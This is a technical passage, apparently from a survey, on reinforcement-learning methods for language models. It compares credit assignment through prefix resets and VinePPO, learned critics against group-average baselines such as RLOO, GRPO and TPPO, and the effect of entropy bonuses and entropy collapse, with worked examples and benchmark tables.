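Knowing exactly how each token changes the state doesn't make it easy to find a good response. Go also has fixed, known rules, yet it took decades to build programs that could beat the best players. *REBEL* (2024) points out that the number of possible responses, each a separate action in the bandit view, grows exponentially with length.

A random policy needs about 10²⁰ attempts to open a lock with a 20-digit code, even though the effect of each key press is perfectly predictable. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reuse your FLOPs* that, for some reward functions and starting models, standard reinforcement learning on text likewise needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the response.

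The one-action view also discards useful information. Two responses may share their first 200 tokens, but a bandit algorithm treats them as unrelated actions. The language model still connects them because it computes both with the same parameters. A single score also doesn't show where a response went wrong. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main advantage of the bandit view is that the agent doesn't need to explore how the environment works, and its drawback is sparse feedback. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for rewarding individual tokens instead.

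It is less clear how much the missing feedback matters. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from final outcomes needs more data than learning from step-by-step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the length. This rules out an exponential penalty, but even a factor equal to the length would mean 8,000 times as much data for an 8,000-token response. The result also assumes that the data cover good behaviour well, which random attempts at the lock don't.

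### Finding where a response went wrong

Because the text so far is the complete state, a trainer can restore any prefix exactly by feeding it back to the model. The trainer can then estimate the value of that prefix by averaging the rewards of several continuations.

Suppose a shirt costs $40, a shop takes 25% off, and a 10% tax applies to the sale price. The correct total is $33. A model writes:

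1. "The discount is $10, so the sale price is $30."
2. "The tax is 10% of $40, which is $4."
3. "The total is $34."

The trainer samples eight continuations from the prompt, eight from the prefix that ends after step 1, and eight from the prefix that ends after step 2:

| Starting point | Correct continuations | Estimated value | Advantage of the step just taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | |
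| After step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| After step 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Finished answer | wrong | 0 | −0.125 |

The estimates show that most of the drop in value happened at step 2. A method with one baseline per prompt would give all three steps an advantage of −0.625, so it would discourage the correct first step as strongly as the mistake. With only eight samples, the drop at step 2 is about three times its standard error, but the small gain at step 1 could easily be due to chance.

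*ForkGRPO* (2026) measured how many continuations such estimates need on GSM8K, using 32 continuations per state as the reference. With two continuations, the average error was 0.29, and the estimated direction of change between neighbouring states was correct 74.4% of the time. With eight, the error fell to 0.07 and the direction was correct 92.3% of the time. Using 16 brought little further improvement. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 32 continuations, which makes them look somewhat more accurate than they are. The test also used diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing strictly from left to right.

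### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) builds this procedure into PPO. The method divides each response into reasoning steps and samples nine continuations from each boundary. The change in average reward from the start of a step to its end becomes the advantage of every token in that step. The method uses the continuations only to estimate values, and trains the policy on the original responses. The value estimates are correct on average even with one continuation per prefix, and more continuations reduce the noise.

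The name VinePPO comes from the "vine" version of TRPO, which also sampled several trajectories from one state. That version needed an environment that could be reset to intermediate states, but Kazemnejad and colleagues note that Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, allows resets only to the start.

The researchers trained supervised fine-tuned versions of RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO for both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on the harder MATH problems. It used the settings they had tuned for PPO and differed only in its value estimates, so the comparison isolates the benefit of better credit assignment.

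This result complicates the conclusion Ahmadian and colleagues drew from their comparison. Their token-level method relied on a learned baseline, so it may have performed worse because its value estimates were poor, not because the prefixes lacked useful information. The tasks also differ, since a mathematical solution has steps that can clearly succeed or fail, while a short dialogue response may not.

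The extra sampling takes a lot of compute. If a response has ten equally long steps and the continuations end at the usual length, sampling nine continuations from each starting point (the prompt and every boundary) generates about 50 times as many tokens as the response itself contains. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the extra tokens, because there are twice as many starting points and the continuations are twice as long. Long reasoning responses therefore need fewer boundaries or fewer samples.

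Fast text generation kept this extra computation manageable. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's on the smaller model and up to twice as long on the larger one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the gradient steps and a third of the total time on the smaller model, and in a little over a third of the steps and two-thirds of the time on the larger one. Increasing the number of continuations from one to three and then nine raised the smaller model's accuracy and shortened training time. VinePPO also saved the 112 GB of memory that PPO's critic needed for the 7-billion-parameter model.

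Kazemnejad and colleagues connect these results to the starting policy. They argue that when training starts from a random policy, it is better to use computation to gather more experience than to perfect each update, but that more careful updates are worthwhile when the model is already capable.

In one sample of MATH solutions, most steps barely changed the chance of success, so evaluating every step boundary wastes much of the effort. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes choosing which states to revisit as perhaps the greatest challenge in using resets. PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a judge model compare several attempts and pick one segment that probably mattered. PROVER then samples continuations only from the two ends of that segment.

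### Training from stored prefixes

Restarts can also change the states from which the model generates its training data. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan et al., 2024) introduced DR-PO, which cuts a human-written response at a random point and has the model finish it. PPO then trains on the part the model wrote. The method needs no extra continuations, so it adds no computation or memory to PPO. Real robots generally can't jump to a stored state like this, and would first have to run an earlier policy to reach a similar one.

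The main test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to the human references 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for PPO, averaged over three training runs. DR-PO's reward was also higher (1.52 against 1.17) at nearly the same KL divergence from the reference model. Both models had already trained on the human summaries during supervised fine-tuning, so DR-PO's advantage came from using them again as starting points.

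Chang and colleagues also varied the share of responses that started partway through a human summary:

| Share of restarts | Win rate against human references |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary PPO) | 60.7% |
| 25% | 61.7% |
| 50% | 66.5% |
| 75% | 64.3% |
| 100% | 68.5% |

The trend is upward but uneven, and each figure comes from a single run. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so this experiment doesn't show how well the method works for long reasoning.

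Setlur and colleagues used stored prefixes to train a model on problems it almost never solves. Their method, PrefixRL, samples from the starting model until it finds one correct solution per problem. It then trains the model to complete prefixes of these solutions and to solve the original problems without a prefix. The prefixes contribute no gradient, which avoids the instability of training on very unlikely tokens.

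The lock shows why this can help. Given the first 19 digits, a random policy finds the last one in about ten attempts. Once it has learned that digit, it can practise from the first 18. Working back to the beginning this way takes about 200 attempts in total, instead of 10²⁰. Real problems can have a similar structure. In several examples, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then rose sharply.

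On hard mathematics problems, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation of the strongest alternative, which first fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. This comparison includes the computation used to find the solutions. Accuracy on the original training problems, without any prefix, ended more than 45 percentage points higher. But the method needs one complete correct solution for each problem, so it can't be used on problems for which none has been found.

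## Can the learned critic be dropped?

The learned critic can be dropped for short responses. In dialogue and summarization, methods that replace it with an average of sampled rewards have done better than PPO, and they avoid training a second network. In long mathematical solutions, an ordinary critic adds little to such an average, because its predictions barely track the solution's changing chance of success. Several designs from 2026 estimate this chance better, and one has raised accuracy considerably.

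### The two uses of a critic

PPO uses the critic both as a baseline and, when λ is below 1, as a substitute for part of the observed return. Only the second use can bias the gradient.

For a response with no discounting and a single reward R at the end, we can rearrange the GAE formula to separate the two uses:

Âₜ = λⁿ R + (1 − λ)(Vₜ₊₁ + λ Vₜ₊₂ + … + λⁿ⁻¹ Vₜ₊ₙ) − Vₜ

Here n is the number of tokens that follow the current one, and Vₜ is the critic's prediction just before token t. The weights on R and on the later predictions add up to 1. At λ = 0.95, the value PPO used for robots, the actual reward has a weight of 0.44 when 16 tokens follow, 0.05 when 60 follow and about 5 × 10⁻²³ when 1,000 follow. The advantage estimates for the early tokens of a long response therefore depend almost entirely on the critic. At λ = 1, the later predictions have no weight, and the critic contributes only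 the baseline Vₜ.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from convergence theory. In its bound, the effect of critic errors on the policy update depends on a factor that equals 1 − λ^(H−1) for an undiscounted task of H steps, so the effect vanishes at λ = 1. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the critic can represent the true values exactly, so it doesn't cover neural networks in general.

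Accepting bias to reduce noise makes sense only if the noise is large, and Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that it is for a fine-tuned language model. They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue with PPO at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Each reduction in λ lowered the reward.

With a perfect critic, λ = 0 would have added no bias and given the least noisy updates. The result therefore means that the critic's errors hurt more than the lower noise helped. The run at λ = 1 still used a critic as its baseline, so the result doesn't show that a critic is useless.

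### REINFORCE, RLOO and PPO on short responses

For k responses y₁ to yₖ to the same prompt x, RLOO estimates the gradient without a critic as

(1/k) Σᵢ [ R(yᵢ) − (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ R(yⱼ) ] ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where R is the reward model's score minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 0, 3, 6 and 9:

| Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
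| 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 9 | 3 | +6 |

Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient correct on average. With a group mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3.35, GRPO's advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

The baseline is noisy when k is small. If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the average of k − 1 of them has variance σ²/(k − 1), so each advantage has variance σ²k/(k − 1). That is 2σ² for two responses, 1.33σ² for four and 1.07σ² for 16. Adding responses beyond the first few hardly improves the baseline, but it still provides more training data.

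Ahmadian and colleagues compared REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and the token-by-token method, which they call vanilla policy gradient. Vanilla policy gradient has a learned baseline, as PPO does, but uses λ = 1 and no clipping. They tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogues from Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset. Every policy and reward model started from the corresponding supervised fine-tuned model.

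The figures are win rates in percent, judged by GPT-4, against reference summaries or the dialogue responses that people had preferred:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

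RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 percentage points. Its lead over REINFORCE may come from using a separate baseline for each prompt instead of one running average, but RLOO also generated two or four times as many responses per training step.

PPO did far worse than vanilla policy gradient on the Llama dialogues, although both methods train a critic. Removing clipping hardly changed PPO's reward in the earlier test, so the gap more likely comes from PPO's reliance on the critic's later predictions.

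The size of that gap also reflects a weak PPO run. PPO's answers on this task averaged only 16.5 tokens, about a quarter as long as RLOO's. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, which put very short answers at a disadvantage. Better tuning might have prevented such short answers, since the researchers tried only two learning rates for PPO and vanilla policy gradient and three for RLOO.

Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check GPT-4's verdicts against human judgements. They used 1,000 test prompts, so the sampling error of each win rate is about 1.5 points. This error is large enough to explain the difference between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient on both Pythia tasks.

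Response length is the most important limit on dropping the critic. In a 50-token response, the chance of success has little room to change partway through, so a prediction for each prefix adds little to an average for the prompt. But a mathematical solution of several thousand tokens can go from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong in one sentence, and an average for the prompt can't reflect that change.

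### Why critics struggle with long reasoning

A critic is usually a copy of a language model with a new output layer that produces one number instead of token scores. The new layer starts with random weights, so the critic's first predictions are arbitrary, while the policy is already competent. If λ is below 1, these predictions influence the policy's first updates and can damage skills it learned in pretraining. InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model, but there is often no reward model to copy when training with verifiable rewards.

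The critic also learns from very little information. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) points out that every prefix of a response has the same training target, the final reward. If a 5,000-token solution is wrong, the target is 0 at every position, including those before the mistake. The average target over many continuations of a prefix would equal the prefix's true value, but training rarely produces the same long prefix twice.

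The correct predictions also keep changing, because each policy update changes both the partial solutions that the critic encounters and their chances of success. In Su and colleagues' analysis, this creates a feedback loop when λ is below 1, because critic errors disturb the policy and policy changes make the critic less accurate.

The critic's task may also be too hard for a single prediction step, because judging whether a half-finished solution will succeed might require working out the rest of it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) cites proofs that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some value functions require more sequential computation than a fixed-depth transformer can perform in one pass. These proofs use specially constructed tasks, so they don't show that ordinary mathematics problems are this hard.

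The researchers therefore kept the policy fixed at Qwen3-8B-Base and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. Larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds. This pattern fits the theory, but sparse training targets could also produce it.

### What an ordinary critic learns

An ordinary critic mostly learns how hard a problem is. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, froze a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained a critic on its responses. They compared the critic's predictions at about 5,000 points in solutions to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems with the success rate of 20 fresh continuations from each point.

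The critic's average error on data it hadn't trained on was 0.161 at λ = 1 and 0.169 at λ = 0.95. Using the average reward of 40 responses as the value of every point in a solution gave an error of 0.164. After the critic trained on the test data, its error at λ = 1 fell only to 0.152, and its predictions clustered tightly around the group average.

Predicting that average is still useful when a trainer can generate only one response per prompt, but the prediction doesn't show which step went wrong.

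Wang and colleagues tested the critic's predictions during PPO training of Qwen3-8B-Base. They estimated the chance of success at nine points in each response, using up to 128 continuations per point, and checked whether the critic correctly predicted if that chance would rise or fall. It did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, the model wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only answer. The chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

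The comparison with SPPO, another method from 2026, supports the same conclusion. SPPO's critic makes one prediction per prompt and uses it as the baseline for every token. With eight responses per prompt, SPPO reached an average accuracy of 38.0% on mathematics using Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 37.5% for PPO. PPO's critic makes a separate prediction for each prefix, but this gave PPO no visible advantage.

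### Warming up the critic

In 2025, three projects made PPO work on long reasoning by changing how they trained or used the critic. Yuan, Yue and colleagues introduced VC-PPO in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). As Shan and colleagues describe it, VC-PPO first trains the critic alone, on responses from the frozen starting policy. This critic warm-up, also called value pretraining, gives the critic reasonable predictions before they can affect the policy. VC-PPO also sets λ = 1 when calculating the critic's training targets, so the critic learns from actual outcomes instead of its own later predictions.

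VAPO, by many of the same researchers, keeps these changes and makes the policy's λ depend on the response length L:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 L)

This gives a λ of 0.8 for a 100-token response, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. The number of later predictions with substantial weight is roughly 1/(1 − λ), so they always cover about 5% of the response. A fixed λ of 0.95 would cover about 20 tokens regardless of response length. In the original experiments, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with VAPO scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, over 10 points more than with DAPO. Without critic warm-up, it scored about 11%.

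Hu, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary PPO in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), with λ = 1, no discounting and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. Their model outperformed DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1-Zero model, which started from the same base model, with a tenth of the training steps. They also found that their critic assigned low values to repetitive text, which helped keep training stable.

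These repairs prevent collapse, but later tests on smaller models found little or no advantage over group averages. When Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, VC-PPO learned faster than GRPO at first but ended only slightly ahead, with an average accuracy of 50.9% versus 50.0% on six mathematics benchmarks over three runs each. In Wang and colleagues' tests, VAPO scored 3.4 points below GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points below on an 8-billion-parameter one.

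Robotics provides a comparison in which policies don't choose from a huge vocabulary. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) first trained policies to imitate an expert that reached 65% of the target return. They then ran each policy and trained a critic on the returns it earned. The expert's returns might have misled the critic, because the policies imitated the expert imperfectly.

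On 15 simulated tasks, pretraining the critic as well as the policy reduced the number of steps needed to reach the target by 30.9% on average. This count includes the steps used to collect the critic's data. On Walker2D, where a two-legged robot has to walk, training took 190,600 steps when only the policy was pretrained, and the return initially dropped below the expert's level. When the critic was pretrained too, training took 56,100 steps, of which 49,500 provided data for the critic and only 6,000 were PPO training.

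Kernbach and colleagues also tried freezing the policy at the start of PPO while the critic trained, much as VC-PPO does. Their own method needed 20.5% fewer steps on average, but it did no better than policy-only pretraining on three tasks, two of them with humanoid robots. Some of the average gain may also come from a new network design and longer episodes for the critic's data, both of which reduced the steps needed in separate tests.

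The paper's larger figure, an 86.1% saving over PPO without pretraining, covers only the six tasks where that baseline reached the target.

An untrained critic can therefore hold back a competent policy even when the policy controls only a few motors. Starting with a strong policy may reduce gradient noise, as Ahmadian and colleagues argue, but it also means there is more performance to lose when the critic is untrained.

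### Critics that reason before they predict

If one pass through a network is too little computation to judge a partial solution, the critic could write out its reasoning first. Shan and colleagues propose such a critic in GenAC (generative actor-critic), which divides each response into segments of about 120 tokens. After each segment, a second language model reads the problem and the partial solution, reasons for about 300 tokens, and rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10.

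The correct value estimate depends on which policy is solving the problem, so the prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate. Even GPT-5 predicted Qwen3-8B-Base's success poorly with this information, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.164 without it.

The critic first learns to imitate GPT-5's reasoning. It is then trained on responses from the frozen policy, with a reward of 1 − (R − v)², where v is its prediction and R is the outcome, 0 or 1. This reward is highest on average when v equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.6, a prediction of 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.76, while a prediction of 1 gets 0.6. This stage reduced the 8-billion-parameter critic's error from 0.137 to 0.051. Finally, the critic and policy are trained together, with λ = 1.

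Unlike ordinary critics, generative critics became more accurate with size and varied little between seeds. They were also better at identifying the best of several possible next segments:

| Number of candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The policy improved much less. In the main comparison, GenAC averaged 51.9% accuracy on the six benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. Shan and colleagues ran GenAC only once, and the best of their three VC-PPO runs reached 51.2%, though they consider GenAC clearly better. The gains came mainly from the competition problems in AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and there was no gain on the easier MATH 500.

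The researchers estimate that GenAC also needed about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO for the same number of policy updates, including the critic's preparation. They suggest using longer segments and training the critic on only some of its predictions to reduce the computation.

### Pooling similar partial solutions

The responses in a group contain more information than their average reward. Chen and colleagues use this extra information to estimate prefix values without a critic or additional continuations. Their first method, Numca, treats two partial solutions as equivalent if they contain the same numbers. Suppose 25 of 40 responses to the earlier shirt problem are correct, so the group average is 0.625. If 16 of the 40 produce the correct $10 discount and $30 sale price, and 12 of those 16 end correctly, Numca assigns a value of 12/16 = 0.75 to the partial solutions that have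 reached those two numbers.

Numca works only where numbers mark progress. Hista, their more general method, compares the language model's internal representations of partial responses. It finds the most similar points in other responses to the same prompt and averages their final rewards, with more weight on closer matches. The table gives average errors for a 3-billion-parameter model, with 40 responses per prompt for the first four methods:

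| Estimate | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, after training on the test data | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| Two fresh continuations | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.113 |

Hista was about as accurate as sampling two new continuations from every point. The reference values are noisy because each comes from only 20 continuations. Where the true chance of success is 0.5, even a perfect method would differ from them by about 0.09 on average.

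Better value estimates again led to modest gains in training. Adding Hista to critic-free methods such as DAPO and CISPO changed average benchmark accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.3 percentage points in most settings. With DAPO, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model improved from 57.2% to 58.3%. Hista made GSPO slightly worse on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a conflict between token-level values and GSPO's single ratio for the whole response. Unlike GenAC, Hista adds very little computation.

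### Predicting changes in value

TPPO (tracking-value PPO), published in October 2026, keeps an ordinary critic's single pass but changes what it predicts. Suppose a partial solution has a 50% chance of success, and its next phrase occurs in 10% of the continuations that succeed and 40% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success change from 1 to 1 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the chance falls to 20%. In general,

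new log-odds = old log-odds + log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

If a phrase lowers the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.2, it changes the log-odds by log 0.25 ≈ −1.39. A standard critic would have to predict 0.5 and 0.2 separately. Wang and colleagues instead have the critic output the change in log-odds at each position, then add up the changes so far and convert the sum to a probability. The critic still learns only from the final reward. Each change affects every later prediction, so the gradient for that change combines the errors at all later positions.

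On mathematics, TPPO outperformed both the group average and other critics. The figures are average accuracies in percent on seven benchmarks:

| Starting model | Responses per prompt | GRPO | PPO | VAPO | SPPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 32.0 | 35.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | – | 37.4 | – | 37.3 | 44.9 |
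| Qwen3-4B | 1 | – | 54.0 | – | 55.4 | 64.1 |

TPPO also raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the coding problems in LiveCodeBench from 61.9% to 73.1%, while PPO lowered it to 57.6%. TPPO's advantage over GRPO's group averages was sometimes small. On mathematics, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct scored 19.9% with TPPO and 19.0% with GRPO.

The reason TPPO works so well is less clear. In a controlled test with a fixed policy, its critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, which is still close to chance, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. Its lead over PPO's critic grew to between 4 and 7 points during training, but that seems a small improvement to produce a gain of 7 to 8 points in accuracy.

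Part of the explanation may simply be that TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1. With a reward of 0 or 1 and λ = 1, the advantage is R − V. An ordinary critic can predict 1.1 for a correct solution, which makes the advantage negative and penalizes a success. TPPO can't make this error. Wang and colleagues report that the signs of TPPO's advantages matched the reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's, but keeping predictions in range could account for much of this. When they gave an ordinary critic the same range and loss function, PPO improved but did not reach TPPO's level, so adding up changes seems to help as well.

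The experiments covered models of up to 9 billion parameters and only tasks with a reward of 0 or 1. The Bayesian formula depends on such rewards, so TPPO would need changes to use a reward model's continuous scores.

### When a critic is worth its cost

A group average is hard to improve on because most of the noise comes from tokens that the model hasn't written yet. If a model solves a problem half the time, the reward's variance is 0.25. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics benchmark, the value of a partial solution typically differed from the group average by about 0.2, which suggests that the variance between partial solutions is about 0.06. At λ = 1, even a perfect critic would remove only this 0.06, or about a quarter of the noise. TPPO's gains at λ = 1 are larger than this calculation suggests.

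A critic can remove much more noise at a lower λ, where its predictions replace the outcome of later tokens. But its errors then bias the policy, and the accuracy of ordinary critics in predicting whether a step helped or hurt is close to chance. Until critics become more accurate, λ = 1 or a value very close to it is safer for long responses.

For short responses, a group average is usually enough if sampling several responses per prompt takes little compute. It needs no warm-up or second network. Shan and colleagues estimate that a GRPO iteration takes slightly more than half as much computation as a PPO iteration with the same number of responses. To reach the same accuracy with no more total computation than GRPO, PPO would therefore have to use about 44% fewer iterations than GRPO, and GenAC about 74% fewer.

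The case for a critic is strongest when sampling more than one response per prompt is impractical, as with tool-using agents whose attempts take a long time, because there is no group of responses to average. TPPO reached 44.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base with one response per prompt, more than GRPO did with eight. A critic can also be worth training for long solutions in which a few steps decide the outcome, if it can identify those steps with less compute than VinePPO, which samples repeatedly from each prefix.

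## Does an entropy bonus still help a policy that starts with low entropy?

The standard entropy bonus barely helps a language model at a small weight, and a slightly larger weight can reduce the output to gibberish. But policies still become certain too early, which is the problem the bonus is meant to address, and this can happen sooner when the policy starts out competent. Methods that preserve uncertainty only where it is useful have worked better, typically raising accuracy by one to three percentage points.

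### Why flattening the distribution backfires

An untrained Atari agent gives similar probabilities to at most 18 joystick moves, and the entropy bonus discourages it from abandoning any of them too soon. Almost every move leaves the game playable. At each point in a sentence, usually only a handful of a language model's 150,000 or so tokens make sense, but shifting probability to the useless ones can also raise entropy.

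Suppose a model assigns all the probability to one next token. If training moves 0.1% of the probability to one sensible alternative, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.008 nats. Spreading the same 0.1% evenly over 150,000 other tokens raises it to 0.020 nats, so the useless change receives two and a half times the bonus.

The damage depends on the weight of the bonus, c. Suppose one of N tokens is right and each of the others lowers the expected reward by Δ. The policy that maximizes expected reward plus c times the entropy gives the right token the probability

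p = 1 / (1 + (N − 1) e^(−Δ/c))

If a wrong token lowers the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points (Δ = 0.05), the right token gets these probabilities:

| Number of actions | c = 0.001 | c = 0.005 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 150,000 | over 99.9% | 13% | 0.1% |

With a large vocabulary, a small increase in its weight can make a harmless entropy bonus ruinous. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, Δ is zero and nothing counteracts the bonus.

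Even a small chance of sampling an invalid token at each step adds up over a long response. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRE* that if invalid tokens receive a share ε of the probability at every step, a response of T tokens avoids all of them with probability (1 − ε)^T. When ε is 0.1%, a 50-token response has a 95% chance of containing no invalid tokens. The chance falls to 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 3,000 for 8,000. This is a pessimistic model of reasoning, because language models can recover from some invalid tokens.

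Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derived a more formal version. For a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every token in every state, the gap between the best possible reward and the policy's reward is at most

g² / (2cC) + c T log(N / M^(1/T))

where g is the size of the gradient that remains when training stops, M is the number of optimal responses, and C depends on the policy and the prompt. The first term contains the benefit of the bonus, since the corresponding bound without it shrinks only in proportion to g, not g². The second term is the bias that the bonus adds. For a single optimal response of 3,072 tokens and a weight of 0.002, the bias term is about 73, although a model that gets one reward of 0 or 1 can't fall short by more than 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at this length, but it shows what makes the bias grow. Going from 18 actions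 to 150,000 multiplies log N by only four, whereas the bias grows in direct proportion to the length.

Shen also varied the number of optimal actions in an artificial task with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

### Tests of the standard bonus

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), entropy bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, while 0.01, the value used with PPO on Atari, made it explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the other settings.

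Yet the same weight of 0.005 ruined a run in which Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. By step 40, the model's distribution over the first token of a response was almost uniform, and its text had become largely meaningless, with high entropy at nearly every position. They suggest that an unlikely token raises the entropy at later positions, which leads to more unlikely tokens. With a weight of 0.001, entropy did not explode, but average accuracy on five benchmarks was 44.5%, barely above the 44.2% without the bonus.

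Huang and colleagues tested the role of response length directly, using PPO with a critic and λ = 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with different length limits. Bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 helped when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every weight they tried did harm once the limit reached 4,096. Similarly, in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a mild bonus helped at 32 tokens but not at 512, where a weight of 0.01 cut accuracy by 64.1 percentage points, to almost zero.

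At a weight of 0.001 and the full length limits, the entropy bonus lowered accuracy in four of six comparisons across two model sizes and three tasks, though every change was smaller than one point. During evaluation, the models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability. If the bonus had shifted a little probability to unlikely tokens, this sampling would have kept those tokens out of the answers, so any harm from the shift probably arose during training.

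### Entropy collapse

Without an entropy bonus, a policy's entropy often falls almost to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy term. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Entropy and accuracy changed little after step 800.

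They found that a simple curve fits accuracy R on test problems to the average entropy per token, H:

R = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. The formula is linear in e^H, the branching factor from earlier, so accuracy rises steadily as the branching factor falls towards 1 and reaches its ceiling of b − a at H = 0. If a model's entropy starts at 0.6 nats and falls to 0.1, its branching factor drops from 1.82 to 1.11, and it has already made 87% of the improvement that the formula allows.

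Cui and colleagues fitted this curve to only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. The algorithms GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all followed the same curve. The researchers interpret this as a trade of entropy for reward, but they don't consider the relation universal, because other studies with different models or data saw different patterns.

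A good fit doesn't prove that a model has to lose entropy to improve. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) applied an ordinary entropy bonus only when entropy fell below its starting level of 0.366 nats, and adjusted the bonus's weight automatically. Entropy dipped and then stayed near that level, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 34.0%. With plain GRPO, entropy collapsed and accuracy reached 31.4%.

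Entropy collapse is still worth worrying about. Shen proves, for the same kind of softmax policy, that the norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the total entropy of a response. A policy with no entropy therefore has a zero gradient and can't learn from it, even if its answers are wrong.

### Why a competent policy loses entropy

Cui and colleagues explain collapse through the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. For a small step of the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the step to the shape of the policy's distribution, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

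ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a | s), A(s, a) )

where η is the learning rate and the covariance is over tokens sampled from the policy. For the ordinary policy gradient, π(a | s) A(s, a) takes the place of the advantage.

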